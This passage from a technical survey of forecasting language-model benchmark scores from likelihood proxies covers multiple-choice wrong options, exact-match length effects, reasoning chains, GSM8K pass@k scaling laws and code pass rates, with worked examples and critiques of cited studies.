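Model B assigns the right option twice the probability that model A does, so its likelihood is better. But it answers incorrectly, because a wrong option's probability is five times as high as under model A. This can easily happen during training. As a model trains on more text about dogs and baths, it assigns higher probability to most sensible sentences on those subjects, including the wrong continuations in a HellaSwag question.

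A sigmoid fitted to the likelihood of the right option alone can still predict the score on a whole benchmark. If the wrong options become steadily more probable as the right ones do, each average likelihood of the right option corresponds to a typical level of competition from the wrong ones, and the fitted curve accounts for it. The curve fails when this relationship changes, for example because training on a different corpus makes the wrong options more plausible without helping the model reject them.

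Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much predictability the wrong options cost. They split the calculation of a multiple-choice score into steps:

$$\log p(\text{correct}) \;\to\; p(\text{correct}) \;\to\; \frac{p(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)} \;\to\; \text{accuracy}.$$

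The third quantity is the correct option's share of the total probability the model assigns to the listed options. This share is about 67% for model A and 44% for model B, if the remaining options have negligible probability.

The researchers applied each step to models from five families on twelve benchmarks. One family, Pythia, has eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. For every question, they computed the correlation between training compute and the quantity at each step across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, the log-likelihood of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 on about 90% of questions in every family. Converting log-likelihoods to probabilities doesn't change the correlation, which uses only ranks. Dividing the right answer's probability by the total for the listed options reduced the proportion of questions above 0.75 to 40%, and converting the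 resulting shares to accuracy lowered the correlations further.

The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The researchers ranked the steps by their correlation with compute for every combination of benchmark, model family and summary statistic. The steps fell in the expected order in at least 82% of cases under each of three correlation measures.

Multiple-choice scores lose most of their predictability when the wrong options enter the calculation, before any rounding to right or wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the common explanation that scores are unpredictable because accuracy jumps from zero to one while the underlying probabilities change gradually. They used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the options' shares and the ideal answer (one for the right option and zero for the rest). The Brier score changes gradually, but its correlation with compute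 was about as weak as that of the right option's share.

The rounding does matter for the last step, and part of its effect is simple arithmetic. Suppose a question goes from always wrong to always right at some level of compute and never changes back. If a fraction $q$ of the models are above that level, the rank correlation between compute and accuracy is

$$\rho = \sqrt{3q(1-q)}.$$

This correlation is at most 0.87. It falls below 0.75 whenever the switch happens in the first or last quarter of the models, even though the question behaves as predictably as possible. So a low correlation for accuracy on one question is weak evidence that the question is unpredictable. The drop from 90% to 40% is more informative, because a share can take any value between zero and one.

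### Single questions and whole benchmarks

With four options, the model always answers correctly if the right option's share is above 50% and always answers wrongly if it is below 25%. In between, the result depends on how the other options divide the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues give an example in which the right option has 40%. The model answers correctly if the three wrong options have 20% each, but not if one of them has the whole 60%.

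Forecasters need the average over a benchmark, and Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such differences do not cancel out even over thousands of questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the answer only if one of the two was close to overtaking the right option, so there is no reason to expect the gains and losses to balance.

This is a good argument against assuming that the errors cancel, but it doesn't show that average accuracy is erratic. The ladder's sigmoids fit average accuracy to within a few percent using only the likelihood of the right answer. Krajewski and colleagues compared average accuracy with several proxies, including log-probability, evaluation loss and the Brier score, and found the correlations strong enough that the choice of proxy is "unlikely to be a limiting factor in prediction accuracy".

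The results are compatible, because an average can follow a smooth curve even when the individual questions do not. But a close correlation among existing models doesn't guarantee that new models will follow the same curve. On ARC Challenge, for example, the fit on the ladder was close, but the forecasts were still ten points off.

### Putting the wrong options into the proxy

An obvious response is to use a proxy that includes the wrong options. Bhagia and colleagues tried this with *task cross-entropy*. In its standard form, the cross-entropy over a set of options is the negative logarithm of the right option's share:

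$$\mathrm{CE} = -\ln \frac{p(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)}.$$

The new proxy is 0.41 nats for model A and 0.81 for model B, so the better value now belongs to the model that answers correctly. When the sigmoid was given the targets' true proxy values, the new proxy reduced its average error from 3.6% to 2.75%.

The complete forecast, however, got worse. The average error rose from 3.8 to 5.1 points for the 7B model and from 4.2 to 5.3 points for the 13B. On MMLU, the 7B error rose from 0.6 to 9.0 points. Schaeffer and colleagues' correlations suggest that including the wrong options makes the proxy a better guide to accuracy but harder to extrapolate from compute. In this case, the added error in the first stage outweighed the improvement in the second.

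Bhagia and colleagues kept the likelihood of the right answer as their main proxy, noting that it worked best on MMLU, the benchmark they cared about most. They compared the proxies on the same two target models they were forecasting, so the very small MMLU errors in the table probably somewhat understate the error a developer should expect on a new model.

Evidence from ranking corpora supports the same conclusion. One proxy in *DataDecide* is the margin, the probability of the right option minus that of the most probable wrong one. It is 0.01 for model A and −0.01 for model B, and a model answers a question correctly exactly when its margin is positive. Yet such proxies tended to begin outperforming the probability of the right answer only once the small models' compute was close to the target's.

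Task cross-entropy doesn't determine accuracy either. In the example with a share of 0.4, it is 0.92 nats whether the model answers correctly or not. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest extrapolating the probability of each wrong option on each question separately. They found that right and wrong options tend to become more probable together, so there may be a usable trend. But at any given probability for the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and they left the extrapolation to future work. A 2026 review by Patel and colleagues still lists modeling both right and wrong options as a requirement for accurate prediction.

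### A forecast of 22 tasks in 2026

Forecasters still use the simpler proxy. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* builds on Meta's method to forecast the CORE score, using the average NLL per token of the correct answer. CORE is the average score on 22 tasks, each rescaled so that guessing scores zero and a perfect result scores one.

The researchers first dropped five tasks that gave little signal in small models. They kept a task only if their most extensively trained standard model scored at least two points above chance and accuracy rose fairly consistently with training. Each of the remaining 17 tasks has a separate power law for each architecture but one sigmoid for both, so the forecast assumes that a given answer NLL implies the same accuracy in either architecture. The sigmoid has only two constants, because the rescaling fixes its ends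 at zero and one. The researchers averaged the 17 predicted scores and multiplied the average by 0.869 to estimate the score on all 22 tasks.

For the 7.4-billion-parameter model left out of the fits, the predicted score was 0.3837, which is 0.0028 below the measured score. The measured score had a standard deviation of 0.0015 when the evaluators changed the worked examples in the prompts. The model's average answer NLL was within 0.002 of its forecast, but its loss on general web text was 0.03 lower than predicted.

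This was an easier test than the ladder's. The model used eight times the compute of the largest model in the fits, compared with about 80 and 200 times for the OLMo 2 targets. The forecast was also of an average across tasks, so errors on single tasks partly cancel.

Only eight of the 17 fitted CORE tasks are multiple-choice. Two others ask which of two contexts makes a shared ending more probable. The remaining seven, which include *Jeopardy!* questions and the reading-comprehension set SQuAD, have short written answers. The model passes a question in these tasks only if it correctly predicts every token of the reference answer. It is certain to pass if it gives each of those tokens a probability above one half, so likelihood and score remain closely connected. None of the 17 tasks lets the model write out its reasoning before answering or involves running a program it has written.

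## Exact match: one reference answer and many ways to reach it

An exact-match grader accepts any output whose extracted answer is correct, so the likelihood of one reference answer is only part of the model's probability of success. It can be nearly all of that probability when answers are short, but only a tiny fraction when the model reasons before answering.

### Short answers without reasoning

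Suppose the model answers immediately and the evaluator samples at a temperature of 1, which means drawing tokens from the model's unmodified probabilities. If $A(x)$ is the set of strings that the grader accepts for question $x$, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) = \sum_{y \in A(x)} p(y \mid x).$$

Each string includes the token that ends the answer, so the strings are mutually exclusive and their probabilities can be added. If a model asked who wrote *Hamlet* gives "William Shakespeare" a probability of 0.5 and "Shakespeare" 0.3, and the grader accepts both, it succeeds 80% of the time. A terser model might give them 0.2 and 0.7 and succeed 90% of the time. If the benchmark's reference answer is the full name, the terser model has a lower reference likelihood (0.2 rather than 0.5) even though it answers correctly more often.

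When the grader accepts only one string, the reference probability equals the chance of success. Even then, the average NLL over a benchmark doesn't determine the score. Suppose that on a two-question benchmark, one model gives the right answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives both 0.3. Both models have an average NLL of 1.20 nats, because $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.3 \times 0.3$, but their expected scores are 50% and 30%. The score averages probabilities and the proxy averages their logarithms, so a curve fitted from one to the other depends on how unevenly a model's ability is spread over the questions.

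Many evaluators use greedy decoding instead of sampling: the software always takes the most probable next token. The model then reproduces the reference answer exactly when the reference token ranks first at every step, and the size of its lead makes no difference. Consider two models with a 20-token answer:

| | Token probabilities | NLL of the answer | Success when sampling | Success with greedy decoding |
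|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | all 0.4, with the best rival at 0.3 | 18.3 nats | 0.000001% | 100% |
| Model D | nineteen at 0.99, one at 0.45 with a rival at 0.5 | 0.99 nats | 37% | 0% |

Model D has a much better likelihood but always fails under greedy decoding, unless the rival token starts another accepted answer. Real models are rarely this extreme, but the example shows that a mapping fitted to greedy scores may not hold for sampled scores, or vice versa.

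An evaluator can check the greedy condition without generating anything, by feeding the model the reference answer and recording whether each token was the model's most probable next token. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) reports both this measure and bits per byte for arithmetic problems. The share of fully correct answers was substantial only for problems with two operands. With three or more, it fell to a few percent for every model, so the main results use bits per byte. The paper also leaves generated answers to GSM8K and MATH out of its main comparison, because all its models with about a billion parameters scored under 3%.

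### Length and the metric explanation of emergence

Both kinds of exact match get harder as answers get longer, because one wrong token is enough to fail. If every token has probability $p$ and the answer has $L$ tokens, the chance of sampling it is $p^L$:

| Probability per token | 1 token | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.006 |
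| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

Raising the per-token probability from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the score from 90% to 99% on one-token answers, from 12% to 82% on 20-token answers, and from nearly zero to 37% on 100-token answers. In this idealized case, the score is $e^{-L\ell}$, where $L$ is the answer length in tokens and $\ell$ is the average NLL per token, so the score decays exponentially in $\ell$ at a rate equal to the answer length. A benchmark with answers of many lengths mixes many such curves.

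Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), used this arithmetic to explain emergent abilities, which seem absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. They assume that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$, which gives

$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx \left[\exp\!\left(-(c/N)^{\alpha}\right)\right]^{L},$$

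with positive constants $c$ and $\alpha$. For large $L$ this curve stays near zero and then climbs steeply, although nothing abrupt happens to the loss. The explanation has two further parts: a small test set can't distinguish a tiny success rate from zero, and researchers have often tested too few large models to see the shape of the rise.

The formula treats tokens as independent, though the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that this is not true. For a single reference string, $p^L$ is still exact if $p$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. The approximation comes from using the same $p$ for every question.

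The researchers tested the explanation by having four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size on answers of four or five digits. The improvement was gradual when the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to turn the output into the right answer. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, multiple-choice grading and exact string match accounted for more than 92% of the cases that other researchers had labeled emergent.

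Four models are few for judging whether a curve is smooth, and the choice of edit distance drew criticism. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where an answer of 2724 is one edit away from correct but wrong by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) raises a more direct objection for forecasting. On a word-unscrambling task, edit distance barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones and correlated poorly with exact match. The paper reports the same problem with a second partial-credit measure, and concludes that even a perfect forecast of that measure would be too noisy to convert back into accuracy.

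Partial credit doesn't always produce a smooth curve either. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* used BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which reward overlap or similarity with a reference text, to score three BIG-Bench tasks with written answers, and scores still rose suddenly under every metric. Schaeffer and colleagues would dispute part of this evidence, since they list a version of ROUGE among the metrics that can distort the trend.

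*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested a continuous counterpart of exact match: the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, averaged over the answers. This is a sensible choice because one wrong token is enough to fail exact match. Even on this smoother metric, training runs that differed only in their random seed fell into two clusters, one of runs that had learned the task and one of runs that had not.

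The 2023 argument shows that exact match can rise suddenly while likelihood improves steadily, and that answer length alone can cause this. A forecaster also needs the steadily improving quantity to determine the score, which edit distance fails to do on at least one task. The likelihood of the reference answer determines the score almost by definition when the answer is short and unique, but the two are much less closely related once the model reasons in writing.

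### When the model reasons before answering

Let $z$ be the reasoning that the model writes before its answer $y$. The chance of a correct answer is then a sum over every possible reasoning text:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x) \sum_{y \in A(x)} p(y \mid x, z).$$

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, derive a training method from this expression. They note that nobody can compute the expression exactly, because there are far too many possible texts. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) uses a simpler version in which the reasoning determines the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then the total probability of all reasoning that ends in that answer.

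A reference solution contributes one term to this sum. Suppose the reference solution to the earlier egg problem (six boxes of twelve, five broken) is 40 tokens long, and a model gives each token a probability of 0.7. The model's chance of writing exactly that text is about 0.0000006, yet it might well solve the problem 30% of the time. The reference would then account for about one in 470,000 of the model's correct attempts, and its likelihood alone would give almost no information about the rest.

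Using less of the reference solution doesn't avoid the problem. The probability of "67" straight after the question measures whether the model can get the answer without writing out the steps, which a model that reasons well may not be able to do. If the reference working comes first, the text already reads "72 − 5 =" and only the subtraction is left, so a model that would never have found the first step can still score highly. The likelihood of the full solution covers all the steps, but it also depends on wording that doesn't affect the answer.

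A model can reach the correct answer without following the reference solution. The reference might multiply six boxes by twelve eggs and subtract five, while a model might add the 60 eggs in five full boxes to the seven left in the sixth. If a change in training data makes the second approach more common, the likelihood of the reference solution can fall while the success rate rises. Similarly, a reference program is only one of many programs that can correctly solve a coding problem.

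The grader's extraction rule causes another gap. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes scoring GSM8K both by the bits per byte of the reference solutions and by taking the last number in a generated solution as its answer. If the correct answer is 67, a solution that ends "so 67 are left out of 72" is marked wrong because the rule extracts 72. Changing the extraction rule changes the target metric but not the likelihood of the reference solution, so a mapping from likelihood to exact match fitted under one rule doesn't carry over to another.

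Such effects can be large. In the forum thread *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, the user ChuckMcSneed questioned the model's low MATH score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. The maintainers replied that the model hadn't used the expected wording for a final answer, and that the grader didn't count answers in any other format even when they were mathematically correct. After the leaderboard adopted a more flexible answer parser, many models gained 200 places or more, according to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*.

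A result by Zhou and colleagues shows how unreliable a single accepted string can be as a guide to the whole set. Suppose that, after a given piece of reasoning, the grader accepts $m$ ways of writing the answer, and the model has a total probability $P$ of producing one of them. One way to estimate $P$ is to pick an accepted string at random and multiply its probability by $m$. Another is to let the model write an answer and check it. Both are right on average, but their worst-case variances are

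$$(m-1)P^2 \quad \text{and} \quad P(1-P).$$

With five accepted forms and $P = 0.6$, the worst-case variance of the likelihood estimate is 1.44, compared with 0.24 for sampling. If the model writes its correct answers only as "67", never as "67 eggs" or "sixty-seven", a randomly chosen form will usually have a probability near zero. With only one accepted form, the likelihood estimate has no variance and is the better choice. By this worst-case measure, sampling is at least as good whenever $P$ is at least $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of accepted forms. This result applies to the final answer after fixed reasoning, and whole solutions have far more accepted forms.

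Forecasters also have to decide whether to divide the NLL by length. Suppose a 10-token solution has a probability of 0.8 per token and a 100-token solution has 0.9. The short one is far more likely to appear word for word, with a total NLL of 2.2 nats against 10.5, but the long one looks better per token, at 0.11 nats against 0.22. Neither number is the chance of solving the problem. Adding a predictable closing sentence that repeats the answer to the reference would also improve the per-token average without making the problem easier. Zhou and colleagues use a geometric mean per token to compare the probabilities of long reasoning texts because the raw ratios vary too much to use, and they accept some bias in return.

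### A test on GSM8K and MATH

Despite these gaps, the likelihood of one reference solution did surprisingly well as a proxy for solving word problems. Schaeffer and colleagues tested it in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, the 2025 paper mentioned earlier for pass@k.

They used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on up to 300 billion tokens of the same corpus, and took eight checkpoints of each size. They tested each checkpoint on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH. For each problem, they sampled at least 16,384 solutions at a temperature of 1, then continued until they had ten correct ones or 32,768 in total. Across all checkpoints, they sampled about 500 million solutions for GSM8K and 400 million for MATH. With this many samples, they could measure success rates far below 1% and estimate pass@k for $k$ up to 10,000.

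The paper estimates that the GSM8K samples cost over $112,000. That is probably too high, because the calculation uses 320,000 samples per problem where the text gives 32,000. The stated timings and the total number of samples suggest a cost between $11,000 and $20,000. Computing the likelihood of a reference solution takes a single pass over the text, but fitting the mapping still requires pass rates for the small models, so the proxy doesn't remove the cost of sampling.

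The researchers fitted three laws, each with its own constants for every value of $k$. The first predicts the pass rate from compute:

$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) = E_0(k) + \frac{C_0(k)}{C^{\alpha(k)}}.$$

The second separates parameters $N$ from training tokens $D$ (its five constants also depend on $k$):

$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) = E_1 + A\,N^{-\beta} + B\,D^{-\gamma}.$$

The third is a mapping from the reference solutions, and $G$ stands for their average probability:

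$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) = \xi_0(k) + K_0(k)\,\bigl[-\log G\bigr]^{\kappa(k)}, \qquad G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(\text{reference}_i \mid \text{problem}_i).$$

The law in compute follows from the law in parameters and tokens if developers always split their compute in the best way. For a fixed product $ND$, the sum of the two shrinking terms is smallest when $\beta A\,N^{-\beta} = \gamma B\,D^{-\gamma}$. Substituting that split back in leaves a single power law in $C$ with the exponent

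$$\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{\beta} + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{-1}.$$

If $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.3, for example, $\alpha$ is 0.15. A model with $r$ times the best number of parameters for its compute has a reducible error larger by the factor

$$\Phi(r) = \frac{\gamma}{\beta+\gamma}\,r^{-\beta} + \frac{\beta}{\beta+\gamma}\,r^{\gamma}.$$

With the same exponents, a model ten times larger or smaller than optimal has a penalty of about 25%. Pythia's developers did not follow the best split. At 300 billion tokens, the smallest model had been trained on over 21,000 tokens per parameter and the largest on 25. This is probably one reason the law with separate terms fit the checkpoints more closely than the law in compute.

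### What the number of attempts changes

On GSM8K, the constant term $E_0$ of the compute law falls from about 2 at $k = 1$ to zero by about $k = 100$, while the exponent $\alpha$ rises from 0.120 to 0.325. The published constants are rounded, but they are enough to work out roughly what the law implies for pass rates:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | pass@1 | pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $2 \times 10^{17}$ | 0.003% | 16% |
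| $2 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.4% | 83% |
| $2 \times 10^{22}$ | 2% | 96% |

Allowing more attempts raises the weak models' scores above zero, but it also changes what the benchmark measures. Answers to GSM8K problems are often small whole numbers, so a model that writes plausible nonsense will sometimes end with the right answer. A model that is right by luck once in a thousand tries is almost certain to succeed at least once in 10,000. The 16% for the weakest models probably includes many of these lucky answers.

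Taken literally, the constant term $E_0 = 2$ for $k = 1$ means that pass@1 would never exceed $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, even with unlimited compute. The equivalent constant in the second law, 3.87, puts the limit at 2%. Olmo 3 7B, which was trained with a different recipe, scores 75.5% on GSM8K, far above both limits. None of the Pythia models scores much above 2%, so the data contain little information about where the curve levels off.

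### How well the three laws forecast

To test forecasts, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted each law only to checkpoints below a compute limit and predicted the result for the checkpoint trained with the most compute, the 12-billion-parameter model after 300 billion tokens ($2.16 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs). They then raised the limit step by step.

For $k$ of 1 and 100, the error of the compute law settled at about 10% once the fit included models within a factor of 100 of the target's compute. For $k = 10{,}000$, the fit had to include models within a factor of about 30. The law in parameters and tokens behaved much the same. It fit the existing models more closely but did not forecast significantly better.

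These are errors in $-\log(\text{pass@}k)$, and how much a given relative error changes the predicted pass rate depends on $k$. At $k = 1$, a 10% error turns a true pass rate of 1.7% into a forecast of 1.1% or 2.5%. At $k = 10{,}000$, the negative logarithm is close to zero, so even a 100% error would turn a true pass rate of 96% into a forecast of 92% or 100%. Comparing relative errors across the two ends of the range can therefore be misleading.

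The law based on reference likelihood forecast about as accurately overall as the other two, slightly better for small $k$ and slightly worse for large $k$. But its constants were more stable. On GSM8K, they were already close to their final values when the fit included only models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target, a gap that covers nearly the whole range of compute in the study. The constants of the other two laws kept changing until the fit included models within a factor of about 30 to 300 of the target's compute.

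The researchers also fitted the three laws to MATH, but they say the main limitation of their work is that it relies on a single benchmark, GSM8K, and a single model family. Stability has not yet been shown to be a general property of the method.

The comparison also favors the reference law in one respect. That law predicts the target's pass rate from the target's reference likelihood, and the paper describes no law for predicting that likelihood from compute. The test therefore appears to cover only the second stage of a two-stage forecast, with the true likelihood supplied. The compute law needs only the planned budget. If the two laws had equal errors in this test, the reference law would probably do worse in a full forecast, where the likelihood would also have to be predicted.

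### Averaging probabilities before taking the logarithm

The abstract describes the third law's input as the log-likelihoods of reference solutions, which suggests an average NLL. The formula for $G$ instead averages the probabilities and takes the logarithm afterward. For long solutions the difference is enormous. Take three solutions of 20, 50 and 100 tokens, and a model that gives every token a probability of 0.6:

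| | Average NLL (nats) | $-\ln G$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens at 0.6 | 28.9 | 11.3 |
| Long solution improves to 0.8 per token | 19.4 | 11.3 |
| Short solution improves to 0.65 per token | 28.4 | 9.7 |

A huge improvement on the long solution has no visible effect on $-\ln G$, while a small one on the short solution lowers it by 1.6 nats. With 128 problems, $G$ can't exceed the largest of the 128 probabilities or fall below 1/128 of it. So $-\ln G$ always lies within $\ln 128$, or 4.9 nats, of the NLL of the single best-predicted solution. If the researchers computed $G$ as the formula states, their proxy for a whole benchmark was mostly a measurement of its few shortest or most predictable solutions. (Long solutions can also vanish numerically: at 0.6 per token, the probability of a 210-token text is too small for single-precision arithmetic and rounds to zero.)

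This may have helped on GSM8K. The pass rate is also an average of probabilities, and for a weak model most of it comes from a handful of easy problems. If the easiest problems tend to have the shortest solutions, $G$ and pass@1 depend largely on the same problems. An average NLL would give equal weight to problems that no Pythia model can solve. This could also explain why forecasts are slightly worse for large $k$, where harder problems start to contribute to the pass rate. The paper doesn't compare the two ways of averaging, so this is a guess.

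### Why one solution predicts so much

Schaeffer and colleagues find their result puzzling. They say there are probably "exponentially many paths from the problem to the correct answer", and they see no clear reason why the benchmark's solution should resemble anything the model is likely to write.

Part of the answer may be that it doesn't have to. Write the chance of success as the probability of the reference multiplied by a factor $R$, which covers all the other ways of being right:

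$$\log P(\text{correct}) = \log p(\text{reference}) + \log R.$$

In the egg example, $R$ was 470,000. However large $R$ is, a curve that predicts pass rate from reference likelihood will fit well if $\log R$ changes regularly as the likelihood improves. The Pythia models share one corpus and differ mainly in size and training length, so a regular pattern is plausible. If pass rate and reference likelihood both follow smooth trends in compute, plotting one against the other must also give a smooth curve, even if the reference solutions have no special connection with how the models solve problems.

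That can't be the whole explanation, because the reference law fitted the checkpoints more closely than the compute law. The likelihood must contain some information about a checkpoint that its compute does not. That information could be specific to mathematical reasoning, or it could be about general quality that any loss would reflect, such as the effect of training a small model for too long. Comparing the likelihood of the reference solutions with that of unrelated text of similar length would help distinguish these possibilities, but none of the three laws uses such a measure.

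The researchers leave open whether the relationship extends to other benchmarks and model families, and whether forecasters can trust it for more expensive models, especially "under optimization pressure". Developers apply this pressure when they use the proxy to select training data. Adding thousands of worked solutions in GSM8K's style to the training data would make the reference wording more probable, and could raise $p(\text{reference})$ a hundredfold while the model solves only a few more problems. $R$ would then shrink, and a curve fitted to the earlier models would overestimate the pass rate.

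## Code pass rates: many programs pass the same tests

Unit tests check only a program's output, so programs with very different text can all pass. An exact-match grader requires specific wording for the final answer, but a code benchmark usually specifies little of the program's text beyond the function's name and arguments.

### The pass rate as a sum over programs

Let $S(x)$ be the set of programs that pass every test for problem $x$. If the evaluator samples at a temperature of 1, the chance that one attempt passes is

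$$P(\text{pass} \mid x) = \sum_{y \in S(x)} p(y \mid x).$$

Expected pass@1 is the average of this probability over the benchmark's problems. The reference solution is only one program in $S(x)$, so its likelihood doesn't include the probability of the other programs in $S(x)$.

The omitted terms usually make up almost the whole sum. Suppose a model's NLL averages 0.5 nats per token on a 60-token reference. The total is 30 nats, so the model's chance of writing exactly that program is $e^{-30}$, or about 1 in 10 trillion, but it might still pass 40% of the time. The gap can be even larger for real models. In the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*, Olmo 3 7B averages 0.362 bits per byte on HumanEval's reference solutions after its second stage of training. At that rate, a 200-byte program has a probability of about 1 in $6 \times 10^{21}$, yet 49% of the model's HumanEval attempts pass.

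Many of the other passing programs differ from the reference only in small choices. For example, a problem might ask for the sum of the even numbers in a list. One solution loops over the list and keeps a running total, so it has two variables to name. Twenty plausible names for each give about 400 programs. Each optional comment, blank line or equivalent way of testing for evenness doubles the number, and ten such choices bring it to about 400,000.

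Consider three models on an invented problem with a very short solution:

| | Probability of the reference | Probability of all other correct programs | NLL of the reference | Pass rate | Reference's share of correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 0.02 | 0.08 | 3.91 nats | 10% | 20% |
| Model F | 0.02 | 0.58 | 3.91 nats | 60% | 3.3% |
| Model G | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.61 nats | 70% | 1.4% |

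Models E and F have the same NLL, so any mapping from NLL to pass rate predicts the same pass rate for both, although F's actual pass rate is six times E's. Model G has the worst NLL and the best pass rate.

### What must hold for the proxy to work

The reference's share, shown in the last column of the table, determines whether the proxy works. It is the inverse of the factor $R$ used above for word problems. As with $R$, a fitted curve can account for changes in the share if the share varies with the reference's likelihood in the same way for every model. The forecast fails when two models with the same reference likelihood have different shares, as E and F do.

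The reference solution's share of the total probability of passing programs can change a lot during training. Between the first and second stages of Olmo 3 7B's training, its bits per byte on HumanEval's solutions fell from 0.384 to 0.362 and its pass rate rose from 27% to 49%. For a 200-byte program, that drop in bits per byte makes the reference solution about 21 times as likely, while the pass rate became only 1.8 times as high. If we treat these averages as describing one typical problem, the reference solution's share grew about twelvefold.

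A forecast is also sensitive to wording. In the same data, HumanEval rose by about one point for every 0.001 drop in bits per byte. If a change in coding style made a 200-byte reference six times less likely without making the model's programs any worse, it would add 0.013 bits per byte, and a mapping with that slope would lower the forecast by about 13 points. OpenAI avoided this problem in its HumanEval forecast for GPT-4 by extrapolating pass rates directly.

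### What changes the reference's share

**Style in the training data** is probably the most common cause. If a developer adds a corpus of heavily commented code, the model may start 80% of its functions with a comment. A reference without one then has a probability of at most 0.2, which lowers its log-likelihood by at least 1.6 nats, even if the code after the comment is just as good. Type hints, variable names and a preference for loops over one-line expressions have similar effects. An unexpected variable name lowers the reference's log-likelihood mostly where the name first appears, because it is easy to predict afterward.

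**A single decisive token** can affect the pass rate more than all the others combined, but average log-likelihood gives every token equal weight. Suppose a correct program needs `<` in a loop condition and `<=` makes it crash. A model that gets everything else right and gives `<` a probability of 0.2 passes 20% of the time. Raising that probability to 0.8 raises the pass rate to 80%, but lowers the NLL of a 60-token reference by only 0.023 nats per token. Lowering the probability of the reference's variable name from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the NLL by more, 0.038 nats per token, but doesn't affect the pass rate.

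**Weak tests** let wrong programs into $S(x)$. MBPP has three tests per problem. HumanEval's creators reported an average of 7.7, while *Data-efficient LLM Fine-tuning for Code Generation* (2025) gives 9.6. The stricter versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, have about 80 and 35 times as many tests as the originals, according to *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025). Adding tests lowers pass rates but doesn't change the reference solution's likelihood, so each version needs its own mapping from likelihood to pass rate.

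Weak tests may do only modest damage if they inflate every model's score by a similar proportion. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 code models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the original HumanEval and its stricter version. Every model's stricter score was between 80% and 91% of its original score, with no clear trend by model size. A forecaster could correct for most of the inflation with a constant factor.

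Fine-tuning can break this regularity. In the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*, further training of Olmo 3 7B on Magicoder, a dataset of coding exercises, raised its HumanEval score from 26.9% to 53.4% but lowered its HumanEval+ score from 23.2% to 15.9%. MBPP rose from 34.3% to 38.9%, while MBPP+ fell from 28.0% to 2.4%. The report compares such losses to the forgetting that other researchers have seen after fine-tuning. But it is hard to explain the higher scores on the original tests if the model lost skill, and extra tests alone seem unlikely to reject almost every program that passed the original tests. It seems more likely that the fine-tuned model's output format doesn't match the one the stricter benchmarks' software requires.

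**Sampling temperature** changes the pass rate but not the reference solution's likelihood, which evaluators compute from the unmodified probabilities. At temperature $T$, the software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a program's correctness depends on one choice between two tokens. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.6 passes 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.2. A model that gives it 0.4 passes 40% and 12% of the time, respectively. Lowering the temperature widens the gap between the models from 20 points to 76, but neither model's NLL changes.

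The end of the prompt can matter even more. Zheng and colleagues added blank characters to the ends of HumanEval prompts without changing the problems. One extra newline lowered the pass rate of a seven-billion-parameter model with an ordinary tokenizer from 34.1% to 3.0%, and two lowered it to zero. Tokenizers often merge a newline with the characters after it, so a prompt that ends in a newline can force a split that was rare in training. A byte-level model stayed between 25.6% and 28.0% throughout. If the evaluator tokenizes the prompt and the reference solution as one text, the unusual split may never occur, and the likelihood would not reflect the drop in pass rate.

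### Bits per byte on reference solutions in current use

Despite these problems, developers such as the Olmo 3 team routinely track the likelihood of reference programs. As *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes, HumanEval and MBPP supply a reference solution with every problem, so an evaluator can compute the likelihood without generating or running a program. For small models, the likelihood is also far less noisy than the pass rate, especially on MBPP.

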